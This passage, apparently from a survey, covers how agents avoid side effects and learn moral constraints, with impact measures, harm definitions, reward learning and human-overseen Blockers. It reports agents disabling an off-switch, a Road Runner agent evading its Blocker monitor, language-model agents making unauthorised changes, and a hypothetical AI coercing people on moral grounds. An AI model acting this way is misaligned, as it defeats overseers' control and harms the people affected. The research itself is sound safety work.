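The choice of baseline can create odd incentives. If the agent compares the present with the starting state, it is penalized even for changes it did not cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. The robot would then have a reason to stop the potter from moving her own bowls. If the agent instead compares the present with a world in which it had never acted, it can have a reason to undo its own good work. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the robot, so the robot can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty for having changed anything.

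AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase. It penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues wanted this because an agent that expects people to switch it off can increase its options by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. The drawback is that a robot may also be penalized for an improvement such as repairing the potter's kiln.

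They tested these choices in five small grid worlds, each with one possible side effect: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, returning the vase to the belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. AUP avoided all five when it had a model to simulate several steps ahead. A model-free version disabled the off-switch, because comparing one step of action with one step of inaction underestimates later effects. Relative reachability failed on the off-switch and the vase. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass with their baseline and two-sided penalty, so the result is stronger evidence about those two choices than about whether goals are better than states.

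### SafeLife

Those grids had a few dozen states each. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. According to the paper, impact measures needed more research before they could work in environments of this size. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli worked on this problem in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020).

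Their agent earned rewards for building grey patterns or removing red cells. The reward did not depend on the fragile green patterns, which the agent could destroy on its way. At the end of an episode, the side-effect score measured how much the green cells differed from the arrangement that would have developed without the agent. Disturbing one pattern typically added about 4 points to this score.

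The agent had only one auxiliary goal, and nobody chose it for its content. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning to pursue that reward and 3.9 million on the real task with the penalty applied. The table compares this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

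| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Building patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Building patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Removing red cells | About equal | About 75% |

A cruder agent was penalized for every cell that differed from the starting state. It caused fewer side effects than AUP on two of the tasks where nothing moved by itself, but usually earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, it wandered and usually earned no reward.

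In 2020 these were strong results for a penalty that contained no information about green cells, but they varied considerably. In a separate comparison of settings on the first task, the default version caused just over half as many side effects as the unpenalised agent, compared with 28% in the table. Adding auxiliary goals worsened the results, which surprised Turner and colleagues and contradicted their earlier work. At high values of λ, the agent stopped moving.

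The main experiments tested agents in the environments where they had trained. When every episode took place in a new environment, side effects increased, though the AUP agent still caused fewer than the unpenalised agent. This is some evidence of transfer to new layouts, but not to new kinds of harm, because the score counted only green cells.

### Side effects in language-model agents

Agents based on language models now handle email, files and servers, where side effects cause practical harm. In tests for *TheMCPCompany* (2025), GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine on Microsoft's cloud service and could not undo the deletion. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) measures "harmful success", in which a coding agent completes a harmless request but causes damage along the way, for example by deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. AUP would probably penalise deleting a virtual machine,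 since many goals might need one. Relative reachability would probably not penalise weakening access controls, because this makes more states reachable.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of 11 language models on 201 office tasks. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent also comments on an internal ticket that nobody mentioned. A program recorded every change an agent made and compared it with the changes the user had authorised. Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked before acting. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of the runs that achieved the user's goal still included an unauthorised change.

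The constraint "Change only what the user has authorised" does not name a task, and it covers harms that nobody has listed. But to apply it, the researchers had to specify for each task which objects the agent could edit, which fields it could change and whether it could notify anyone. They replaced a list of harms with a list of permitted actions that is specific to each task. The test also measures breaches of authority, whether or not they harm anyone.

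### Blame for what the agent causes

An impact measure penalises change, whether or not it hurts anyone. Another approach defines harm itself. Herlau (2022), in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, trains an agent to avoid causing a bad outcome.

His example is a camper called Albert in a dry forest. Albert gets a reward of 10 for camping at a safe spot and 20 for camping at an unsafe spot that is easier to reach. A campfire at the unsafe spot will burn the forest down, which carries a penalty of 100. But a pyromaniac will burn the forest down anyway, so the totals are −90 for safe camping and −80 for unsafe camping. An ordinary Q-learner therefore learns to camp at the unsafe spot and set the forest on fire.

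Herlau changes the reward using a causal model, a diagram of variables and the equations that connect them. An event is an *actual cause* of the fire if both happened and if, under some suitable contingency, the fire depends on the event. If the pyromaniac had stayed at home, the forest would have burned only if Albert camped unsafely. His unsafe camping therefore counts as a cause, even though with the pyromaniac there the forest would have burned anyway. Further conditions exclude irrelevant factors and some known counterexamples.

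The pyromaniac's act is also a cause of the fire, and the agent shouldn't take the blame for that. It therefore estimates how many steps will pass before each cause occurs, given its chosen action, and compares this with the action that would delay the cause longest:

blame = 1 − (expected time after the chosen action) / (longest expected time)

If the agent could delay its own unsafe campfire for 100 steps but lights it after 1, its blame is 0.99. The agent can't affect when the pyromaniac starts a fire, so the ratio of the actual delay to the longest possible delay is close to 1 and its blame is close to 0. The agent then multiplies the penalty for the fire by its highest blame for any one cause.

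In the experiment, the learned blame was 0.989 for the unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac. These values make unsafe camping worth about 20 − 99 = −79 and safe camping about 10, so the agent camps safely. Herlau repeated the training 50 times, and the agents reliably settled on the safe spot.

The agent learned which causes it could influence, but Herlau drew the causal diagram, specified how the agent's situation determines the variables in it, and set the penalty for a fire at 100. A carrying robot built this way would need a variable for broken bowls and a number for how bad they are. If it moved on to mopping and the diagram had no variable for the rug, it could soak the rug without being assigned any blame.

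### Harm as being worse off

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts from the definition, accepted by many philosophers, that an action harms a person if she would have been better off if the agent had not performed it. The paper compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of the people who have it. Of 100 patients, the first treatment cures 60 and does nothing for the other 40, of whom 20 survive anyway. The second cures 80 and kills 20. Both leave 80 people alive, so an agent that looks only at survival rates has no reason to prefer one to the other. But the first treatment kills nobody, while 10 of the 20 patients killed by the second would have lived without it.

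To measure this, the agent takes the outcome that occurred and uses a causal model to infer what would have happened to the same person under a default action, here no treatment. The harm is the amount by which she would have been better off, or zero if she would not have been. The expected harm is 0 for the first treatment and 0.1 for the second. Richens and colleagues then subtract the harm from the person's utility, the number that says how good an outcome is for her:

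V = U − λh

With λ = 1, the first treatment scores 0.8 and the second scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The paper also proves that, after certain changes in the environment, agents that cannot reason about what would have happened otherwise are bound to choose harmful policies. This makes its definition relevant to constraints that must still hold in a new setting.

The definition also does better than AUP on permission. Soaking a discarded rug leaves its owner no worse off, so the harm is zero, while soaking one in use does harm her. The definition can also count a lie as harmful if the person prefers not to be deceived. But it gets these results only because the utility function already includes what the person cares about. Besides that function, the definition by Richens and colleagues requires a causal model and a default action. The measured harm depends on which default is chosen. If the usual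 practice in the workshop is to deliver by the short route, a robot that takes this practice as its default breaks the bowls but does no harm by the definition.

Albert's forest is a hard case for a simple comparison, since nobody is worse off for his campfire if the forest burns anyway. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) offers a rival definition based on actual causes. Richens and colleagues reply that the apparent counterexamples to their account are familiar puzzles about causation, which a more detailed causal analysis can resolve. For a designer, the dispute affects which agent gets the blame but doesn't remove the need for values, because the rival definition also requires a utility function and a default level of utility. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes both accounts and also assumes a given measure of what counts as good.

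### Would an agent that avoids harm be safe?

Even a correct definition of harm may not make a powerful agent safe. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, distinguishes an AI that follows plausible moral principles from one that doesn't unduly harm or endanger people. A rude and dishonest chatbot that only a few researchers can use is immoral but fairly safe. He is mainly concerned with the reverse case, an AI that follows plausible moral principles but is unsafe.

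He starts from the principle, which many ethicists accept, that the reasons against harming are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting. Creating a person causes all the pains of that person's life as well as its pleasures. If harm is acceptable only when the benefits are dramatically greater, and an ordinary life doesn't contain dramatically more good than bad, then having children is wrong. A capable AI that accepted this conclusion might expect people to use the AI to create enormous numbers of new lives, and might try to prevent that by disabling people, sterilising them or persuading them to stop.

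The λ in Richens and colleagues' formula expresses a similar asymmetry. Compared with the default, an action is worth its benefit minus (1 + λ) times its harm. With λ at 20, an action that brings 10 units of benefit and 1 of harm scores 10 − 21 = −11, so the agent prefers the default. D'Alessandro considers counting harms only twice as heavily as benefits, which corresponds to λ = 1, but notes that a theory with a small asymmetry starts to look like one that seeks the best overall outcome.

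Defenders of such principles can reply that a duty not to harm governs what the agent itself does, and does not permit it to attack people to stop them having children. D'Alessandro answers that the agent might act now to prevent its own future wrongs. This is disputable, because some philosophers hold that an agent may not break a constraint even to avoid breaking it more often later. Their view would rule out killing but still allow persuasion, which could be dangerous if the AI were extremely good at it.

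The most practical reply is to add safety rules, such as never killing people or always obeying certain humans, and to rank them above the ethical principles. D'Alessandro doubts that this is easy. A total ban on risking serious harm would leave the agent unable to act, much as strict ranking could keep the carrying robot at the door. A permitted level of risk would be arbitrary, and the agent would still have no way to judge which of two forbidden actions is less bad.

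These objections are stronger against rules that forbid harm than against rules about who makes the decision. In Nayebi's design, the two highest-ranked terms require the assistant to wait for a human's decision and to leave the off-switch working, which it can do without estimating how much harm an action might cause. Nayebi proves for a simple one-round game that the chance of a violation stays small if the assistant has learned each term accurately. But a truthful and very persuasive assistant could apparently satisfy every term while talking people into something disastrous. The proof that people benefit on balance assumes that the human switches the assistant off whenever its plan looks worse than stopping, so a person still has to recognise which outcomes are bad.

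## How does an agent learn from the moral consequences of its actions?

An agent can find out that an outcome is bad by causing it and receiving a penalty. Suppose the carrying robot knocks over one of the potter's vases on the short route, and someone assigns a moral reward of −10 to each breakage. The robot can keep these penalties in a separate table from its task rewards, as Neufeld's learner does with violations. If breaking the vase ends the trip, the Q-learning update can be written as

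new value = old value + α × (penalty − old value)

The difference in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between the result and the robot's prediction. With a learning rate α of 0.5, each breakage halves this gap.

| Breakage | Old value | Prediction error | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Second | −5 | −5 | −7.5 |
| Third | −7.5 | −2.5 | −8.75 |

The value approaches −10, but the robot's behaviour changes well before that. If the robot adds the moral value to the task reward, it switches to the long route after the second breakage, as it did with the bowls, because the moral penalty then outweighs the 6 extra points the short route earns. It breaks a third vase only if it takes the short route while exploring, which means occasionally trying an action at random to test whether it has become better.

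### From vases to laptops

A table has a separate entry for each action in each state, so the value of breaking a laptop stays at 0 no matter how many vases the robot has broken. A table also takes a great deal of computation when there are many states. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, a systematic review by Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), mentions chess as an example.

A common alternative is to describe each action by its features and learn a weight for each feature. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, used this method for an agent that plays the video game Pac-Man, with features such as whether a move will eat food. The value of an action is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. After each result, the learner revises every weight:

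new weight = old weight + α × prediction error × feature

In this example, the robot has two features, "breaks something" and "is a vase", each equal to 1 when it applies and 0 when it doesn't. Both apply when the robot breaks a vase, so both weights change. With α at 0.25, each weight changes by a quarter of the error, so their total changes by half of it, as in the table. The first breakage takes each weight from 0 to −2.5, for a total of −5. After three breakages, each weight is −4.375 and the total is −8.75.

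The robot now meets a laptop for the first time. Breaking the laptop has the feature "breaks something" but not "is a vase", so its value is −4.375. The robot is half as averse to breaking the laptop as it is to breaking a vase, although nobody has penalised it for breaking a laptop.

Whether that is enough depends on how many points driving over the laptop saves. The robot goes round it on the first occasion, as class avoidance requires, if driving over it would save 3 points, but not if it would save 6. Breaking more vases wouldn't help, because the blame is always split equally between the two weights and neither can fall below −5. The other half of the blame also gives dusting a vase a value of −4.375, though dusting harms nobody. The robot can correct this mistake only through contrasting cases, such as vases it has handled safely.

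In larger problems, a neural network usually replaces the designer's list of features. It forms its own features during training, so the designer may not know beforehand which objects it will treat as alike when it learns from a bad outcome.

### Predicting the harm first

A model-free robot has to break a laptop, or something that shares features with one, before it learns to avoid breaking laptops. A robot that can predict the results of its actions could avoid even the first breakage. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a small robot that makes such predictions with a "consequence engine", a simulation of the robot and its surroundings that runs alongside the ordinary controller. For each action the robot could take next, the engine simulates what would happen to the robot and to anyone nearby, and another program scores the danger to each from 0 (safe)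 to 10 (fatal).

Their example has a robot and a person both heading for a hole in the ground.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |

The robot then takes the action that leaves the person in the least danger or, if the person is equally safe whatever it does, an action that is safe for itself. Here it moves ahead and right, because a low-speed collision is less dangerous for the person than the hole.

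In the trials, a second robot played the person. It drove straight towards a virtual hole that it could not detect, turning away only from obstacles. Every half second, the ethical robot's engine compared the predicted outcomes of about 30 possible actions over the next 10 seconds. On its own, the ethical robot always avoided the hole. In every run with one "person" present, it left its path, headed the other robot off and then went on to its goal.

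Winfield and colleagues then added a second "person", so that two were heading for the hole at about the same time. In 33 runs reported in a blog post (Winfield, 2014), the robot saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. There was time to save at least one, but the robot sometimes started towards the first, turned towards the second and reached neither, which Winfield called dithering. The robot repeated its comparison every half second and had no rule for breaking a tie or for finishing a rescue it had begun. Winfield and his colleagues deliberately left out a tie-breaking rule, partly because they thought ethicists should decide on one.

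The robot's designers chose its danger scores and programmed its model of the world, so it learned neither. Because the model was programmed in advance, the robot could not respond to changes in its environment. A model-based learner would have to acquire the model from experience, by comparing what it predicted with what happened. The trials therefore support only the conclusion that a simple robot can predict harm to others fast enough to act on the prediction. Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot* similarly claims only that such a robot attends to one kind of moral consideration, which is much less than choosing the right action all things considered. *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, by Winfield and Vanderelst, describes a later design that also relies on internal simulation instead of checking logical statements.

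A robot that carries objects and has such an engine could avoid breaking a laptop it had never touched, but only if its simulation predicted that the laptop would break and someone had assigned a score to breaking things in general.

### Asking and watching

Two early studies gave agents moral information without letting them do harm first. *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) uses Stuart Armstrong's Cake or Death problem. An agent doesn't know whether baking cakes or killing people is ethical, and it gives each possibility a probability of one half. It can bake a cake for one person, kill three people, or ask a companion which is ethical. Baking scores 1 if it is ethical, killing scores 3 if it is ethical, and the wrong choice scores 0. Asking carries no penalty.

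- Baking at once is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
- Killing at once is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.
- Asking, then doing whatever is ethical, is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

The agent's best policy is therefore to ask. In Armstrong's own version, the agent maximises an average of the possible ethical theories, weighted by how likely each currently seems. Its goal then changes with its beliefs, which can give it a reason to avoid learning which theory is correct. Abel and colleagues removed this incentive by treating the correct ethics as a fixed but hidden fact about the world, so learning more about it can only help the agent.

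The margin is small, however. If asking lowered its score by more than 0.5, the agent would kill three people on a guess, because a wrong killing scores 0, the same as a wrongly baked cake. If a wrong killing scored −100, killing on a guess would have an expected score of (3 − 100)/2 = −48.5, and an agent that couldn't ask would bake a cake instead.

A second problem, Burning Room, is closer to the carrying robot. A robot has to fetch an object from a room by a short route or a long one, and it doesn't know whether its owner cares more about the object or about the robot. If there is a fire, the short route leads through it. The short route is then worth 6.5 if the owner prefers the object and −11 if she prefers the robot, while the long route is worth 5.7. Asking the owner first subtracts 0.5. Abel and colleagues conclude that the robot should ask when there is a fire, but on their figures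 this depends on its initial belief about her preference. At even odds, asking is worth (6.5 + 5.7)/2 − 0.5 = 5.6, slightly less than taking the long route without asking. Asking is better than taking the long route only if the robot is more than 62.5% sure that the owner prefers the object.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object that Cake or Death makes killing three people the right act in one of its two cases. They grant that this case might represent only what the agent does not know. More generally, they object that the agent acquires a moral policy incidentally, as a result of maximising expected reward.

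The other study is the Pac-Man experiment by Noothigattu and colleagues. In the ordinary game, Pac-Man eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase him, and after swallowing a capsule he can eat the ghosts for extra points. The researchers wanted an agent that would not eat ghosts, and they used inverse reinforcement learning rather than giving it that rule. In this method, the learner watches someone act and infers a reward function that would explain the behaviour.

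Noothigattu and colleagues would have preferred demonstrations from people, but for Pac-Man they used a program to generate 100 of them. They trained this program on the game's own rewards plus a penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost, then made it move at random 3% of the time to imitate human error. As a check, they also ran the method on 100 games by a player that ate ghosts freely.

| Event | Reward in the game | Weight inferred from ordinary play | Weight inferred from play that spares ghosts |
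|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | +10 | +0.00244 | +0.00284 |
| Winning | +500 | +0.13880 | +0.05507 |
| Eating a ghost | +200 | +0.28249 | −0.97059 |
| Losing | −500 | −0.94917 | −0.23434 |

Knoks and Slavkovik list the game's rewards with losing before eating a ghost but give the inferred weights in the original order, so the two lists don't match. They also print the weight for winning as 0.5507, which is ten times too large.

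An agent trained on the weights in the last column on average ate 0.03 ghosts and scored 1,269 points per game. A player that eats no ghosts can score at most 1,370. A second agent, trained only on the game's rewards, averaged 1,676 points. Another program then switched between the two agents' policies during play. A number λ set how much the inferred constraint counted. Pac-Man ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or lower and almost none when it was above 0.22. At moderate values of λ, the program used the points-seeking policy until the ghosts became edible, then the ghost-sparing policy until that phase ended.

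The agent inferred a penalty for ghosts from what the demonstrator avoided, not from anything that happened to a ghost, so it did not learn from consequences. It would have inferred the same penalty if the demonstrator had avoided ghosts out of superstition. Knoks and Slavkovik add that the inferred rewards mix points for dots with the penalty for ghosts, so there is no separate moral reward that would justify calling the behaviour moral. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) extended the method by looking for the smallest set of constraints that fits the demonstrations.

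### Someone has to judge the result

Before an agent can learn from breaking a vase, someone, or some device that someone built, has to recognise the breakage and assign it a value, such as −10. In the studies that Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed, most researchers made their agents behave ethically by changing the reward function or the policy, and a majority did not state explicitly what ethical standard they were using.

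Even an agent that appears to develop its own character depends on a standard set by its designer. In *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, Stenseke (2022) built agents with dispositions modelled on virtues and placed them in a simulated world where they had to balance cooperation against self-interest. After each action, an agent's dispositions changed according to whether the action had raised or lowered its *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's word for flourishing. The agents learned from experience, but Stenseke had decided what would count as flourishing.

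People may also judge the same result differently. Suppose the potter gives −10 for a chipped cup and the workshop's owner gives 0. If they take turns judging, and the learning rate is 0.5, the robot's value for chipping a cup eventually alternates between about −6.7 after the potter judges and −3.3 after the owner does. Abel and colleagues list the choice of teacher as an open problem. One person could teach the agent and take responsibility for what it does, or the agent could learn everyone's preferences and try to satisfy some combination of them. Choosing between these is itself an ethical decision, and the agent cannot make it from its experience of broken cups.

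### Late harm and shared causes

The vase breaks as soon as the robot hits it, so the robot can easily learn from the collision. Often, though, the harm comes later. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a study of agents trained to play Atari video games, notes that a player who loses a point in Pong, a simple table-tennis game, may have made the critical mistake hundreds of frames earlier.

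Q-learning can pass a penalty back to an earlier action, but the discount factor γ shrinks it at every step. The agents in *Trial without Error* had a γ of 0.99, so a penalty of 10 that arrives 300 frames after a mistake lowers the mistake's estimated value by only 10 × 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.5. If the mistake brings an immediate gain of 1 point, the agent will learn to make it.

A robot that doesn't discount future penalties can still attribute a penalty to the wrong action. Suppose it leaves the freezer door open in the evening, and the owner finds the spoiled food the next morning while the robot is sweeping. If the robot's state records that the door is open, it can trace the penalty back through the night to the moment when it walked away. Otherwise, it can't tell an evening with the door open from one with the door shut, and it attributes the penalty to sweeping.

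Some harms also have several causes. Suppose a carrying robot and a cleaning robot each shake the potter's shelf, and a bowl falls only because both shook it at once. Penalising both robots teaches each to avoid a movement that is harmless on its own, but if neither is penalised, bowls will keep falling. Herlau's method can divide the blame more sensibly, but someone must first draw a diagram of the causes.

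### Luck

Suppose a hurried route breaks a vase on one trip in ten, with a penalty of 10 each time, so the average penalty is 1 per trip. A robot with a learning rate of 0.5 will probably not learn this average. If a vase breaks on the first trip, the value the robot assigns to the route drops from 0 to −5, five times worse than it should be, and if the robot then avoids the route, it cannot correct the mistake. If nothing breaks, the value stays at 0. The chance of seven trips in a row without a breakage is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, so almost half of all robots would make seven hurried trips without learning that they are risky.

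A lower learning rate reduces the effect of luck. At a rate of 0.01, the value ends up much closer to −1, but only after about 300 trips and about 30 broken vases.

The rescue trials show how much luck can affect the results of a single policy. The robot used the same program in all 33 runs, and small differences in where and when the robots started decided whether it saved two, one or none. A learner rewarded for each rescue would have received the highest reward in 3 runs and nothing in 14 for following the same rule. A model-based agent can do better in principle, because it can judge the hurried route by the one-in-ten risk it predicts instead of by how the last trip turned out. But if it estimates that risk from its own accidents, it also needs many of them.

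### Disasters

A robot can learn about vases by breaking a few, but fires are too dangerous to learn about by causing them. According to Saunders and colleagues, a model-free agent with no prior knowledge learns to avoid a catastrophic action only after trying it or a similar one. To get around this, they tested having a person watch the agent and block catastrophic actions before they happen.

The person sees each action the agent proposes. If the action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty for the proposal. The system records every situation and action, and whether the person blocked the action. After about four and a half hours, a neural network called the Blocker learns from these records to imitate the person's decisions. It then replaces the person and oversees the agent for as long as the agent runs.

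Since nothing in an Atari game is really a catastrophe, Saunders and colleagues chose which events to count as catastrophes. The agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shoot its own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, or lose a life on the first level of Road Runner. An agent without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game.

With the Blocker, the agents learned Pong and Space Invaders without causing a single catastrophe. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, deaths still occurred, but the rate fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

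An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had failed more seriously. Agents in this game tend to discover that dying at the right moment lets them repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. The Blocker stopped the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. That position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, which is probably why the Blocker didn't intervene. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

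This failure is more worrying than an ordinary classification error. The agent received more reward whenever the Blocker failed to prevent a death, so its trial and error worked as a search for the Blocker's weak points.

Saunders and colleagues also tried removing the Blocker and relying on penalties. After the period of human oversight, a comparison agent could carry out catastrophic actions but received a large penalty for each. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain in a game, yet the agent never stopped causing catastrophes. To find out why, the researchers measured how often an agent that had mastered Pong still attempted the forbidden move. It made 0.012 attempts per game while it continued learning, 0.003 with learning switched off, and none if it also always chose its most probable action. They concluded that the cause was *catastrophic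 forgetting*, in which later training overwrites what a neural network learned earlier. An agent that avoids catastrophes gets no new examples of them, so it gradually loses what it learned about avoiding them and eventually causes another.

The robot's two shared weights show how this can happen. After three broken vases, both stand at −4.375. Each time the robot dusts a vase safely, the weight on "is a vase" shrinks by a quarter. After four dustings it is about −1.4, and the value of breaking a vase has risen from −8.75 to about −5.8. The short route is worth 6 points more, which now outweighs that penalty, so the robot goes back to breaking vases. The relapses eventually stop in this small example, because each new breakage moves more of the penalty to the weight on "breaks something", which dusting doesn't change. In Pong, the rate of catastrophes seemed to settle above zero. A robot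 that stores what it learns in a plain table doesn't forget in this way, but it also doesn't apply what it learned about vases to laptops.

The method also takes a lot of human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate this time by multiplying the seconds a person needs per observation by the number of observations per attempted catastrophe and the number of attempts needed to train the Blocker. For Pong this gives 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours. The Blocker takes longer to train with a safer agent. If the agent attempted a catastrophe only about every 100,000 observations, the estimate would rise to about 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms where the player can fall off a ledge, the estimate is at least a year.

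A person could prevent every catastrophe in these experiments at the last moment, without any skill at the game. An overseer with a stop button could likewise save a vase, but not the food in a freezer that the robot left open an hour ago. Saunders and colleagues suggest that model-based agents might eventually learn about some disasters without causing them, much as chemists know to avoid certain chemicals that nobody has ever been exposed to.

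Later work on robots has kept the human overseer but tried to reduce the overseer's work. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, that treats the start of a human intervention as a negative reward. The person's correction doesn't have to be nearly optimal, because the robot learns mainly that it did something worth interrupting. Most such systems still need an operator to watch the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. The paper's own system gives these jobs to an intervention agent that learns alongside the robot, with human takeover as a backstop. Human takeover would be most needed when the robot was about to cause a harm that looked unlike any the intervention agent had seen.

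## How does an agent get from single bad cases to a class of wrong actions?

The potter has complained to the carrying robot three times, each time because it broke one of her vases. Her complaints are consistent with a rule against breaking vases, but also with a rule against damaging other people's property or a rule against touching anything. Any of these rules would stop the robot from breaking vases. However, the vase rule would still let it ruin a rug, and the touching rule would stop it from carrying parcels. If a learner represents actions by features they share, a penalty for breaking vases also applies in part to breaking laptops. How much carries over depends on how the learner's update divides the penalty among those features, not on which rule the potter probably has in mind.

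Children also have to get from single cases to a class of wrong actions. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, point out that adults seldom teach young children moral rules explicitly, and mostly say just "no!" or "don't!" when they do. Children often learn a rule without being told its limits, yet even three-year-olds have a subtle understanding of some rules.

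### The size principle

Bayesian inference is a method of revising probabilities as evidence comes in. The learner lists the rules that the potter might have in mind, gives each a starting probability, and asks how probable her complaints would be under each one. For two rules A and B,

odds after the cases = odds before × (probability of the cases under A ÷ probability of the cases under B)

Suppose the vase rule covers 4 kinds of act, such as driving over a vase or knocking one off a shelf, the property rule covers 20, including those 4, and each complaint concerns one of the kinds covered by the true rule, picked at random. The chance that a complaint concerns driving over a vase is 1 in 4 under the vase rule and 1 in 20 under the property rule. Each vase case therefore favours the vase rule by 5 to 1, and three cases favour it by 5 × 5 × 5, or 125 to 1. A robot that initially considered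 the property rule ten times more likely than the vase rule would, after three vase cases, consider the vase rule 12.5 times more likely.

Then the robot drives over a laptop, and its owner complains. The table gives the probability of the cases under each rule, assuming the rule against touching things covers 100 kinds of act.

| Cases so far | Breaking vases (4 kinds) | Damaging others' property (20 kinds) | Touching things (100 kinds) |
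|---|---|---|---|
| Three vases | 1 in 64 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three vases and a laptop | 0 | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |

The laptop case is impossible under the vase rule, so it eliminates that rule no matter how many vase cases came before. The odds now favor the property rule over the touching rule by 625 to 1, although nobody has told the robot that touching things is fine.

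Statisticians call this preference for the smallest class that fits the *size principle*. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols’s Rational Rules*, explains it with dice. A friend owns dice with 6 to 10 sides, picks one out of sight and rolls it 12 times, and every roll comes out below 6. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but it would be an odd coincidence with the ten-sided one. The six-sided die is about 460 times more likely to produce them than the ten-sided die, a ratio of (10/6)¹².

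Variety therefore matters more than number. Another hundred vase cases would only make the robot surer of the vase rule, and if it allows for mistaken complaints, they could lead it to dismiss later evidence against that rule. Suppose it assumes that one complaint in a hundred is an error about an act picked at random from all 100 kinds. The laptop case then no longer rules out the vase rule, but it favours the property rule by about 500 to 1. That is enough to outweigh three vase cases, leaving the property rule ahead by about 4 to 1. But after ten vase cases and one laptop case, the vase rule would still be ahead by about 19,000 to 1, and the robot would dismiss the laptop complaint as a mistake.

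The 5 to 1 odds also depend on where the cases come from. A teacher choosing examples to illustrate a rule against damaging property would be unlikely to pick three vases in a row, so three vases are evidence for a narrower rule. But if a robot learns from its own accidents and has only ever driven past the potter's shelf, it would have broken only vases whichever rule was right. Each vase case is then equally probable under both rules, so the odds should not change. A robot that treats its accidents as if a teacher had chosen them will draw the class too narrowly.

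### Forbidden to do, or forbidden to allow?

Suppose a vase is sliding off the potter's shelf, and the robot could catch it but has a parcel to deliver. An *act-based* rule prohibits only producing an outcome, so it allows the robot to drive on. A *consequence-based* rule also prohibits letting the outcome happen. The two rules are nested, like the vase rule and the property rule, because the robot could have prevented every breakage it causes, as well as some it doesn't cause.

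Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that the size principle can explain how children arrive at the narrower reading from scant and ambiguous evidence. Rival explanations are that emotions produce such distinctions, or that people are born with a moral grammar, much as Noam Chomsky held for language. The researchers showed people examples of rule violations and then tested them on new ones. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the paper, when every example had the form "someone did something that caused the outcome", people extended the rule to other acts and other outcomes, but not to someone who failed to prevent an outcome. They learned that the rule covered omissions only when the examples included omissions.

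The size principle can't be the whole explanation. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that participants in the 2016 work inferred an act-based rule after a single case in which someone intentionally caused the outcome. If half of the possible violations of the broader rule are acts, one such case favours the act-based rule by only 2 to 1, so the participants presumably expected act-based rules before they saw any evidence.

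That expectation might be innate. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people acquire it as an *overhypothesis*, a belief about what rules are usually like that a person forms from the rules already learned. They tested this in three studies:

- Participants first learned either three act-based rules or three consequence-based rules. When they then learned a new rule, those who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think that it prohibited allowing the outcome.
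- Participants first learned either one consequence-based rule or three. Those who had learned three were more likely to read the new rule in the same way.
- Participants saw examples either of laws against acts or of strict liability laws, which a person can break by accident. Those who saw the strict liability laws were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

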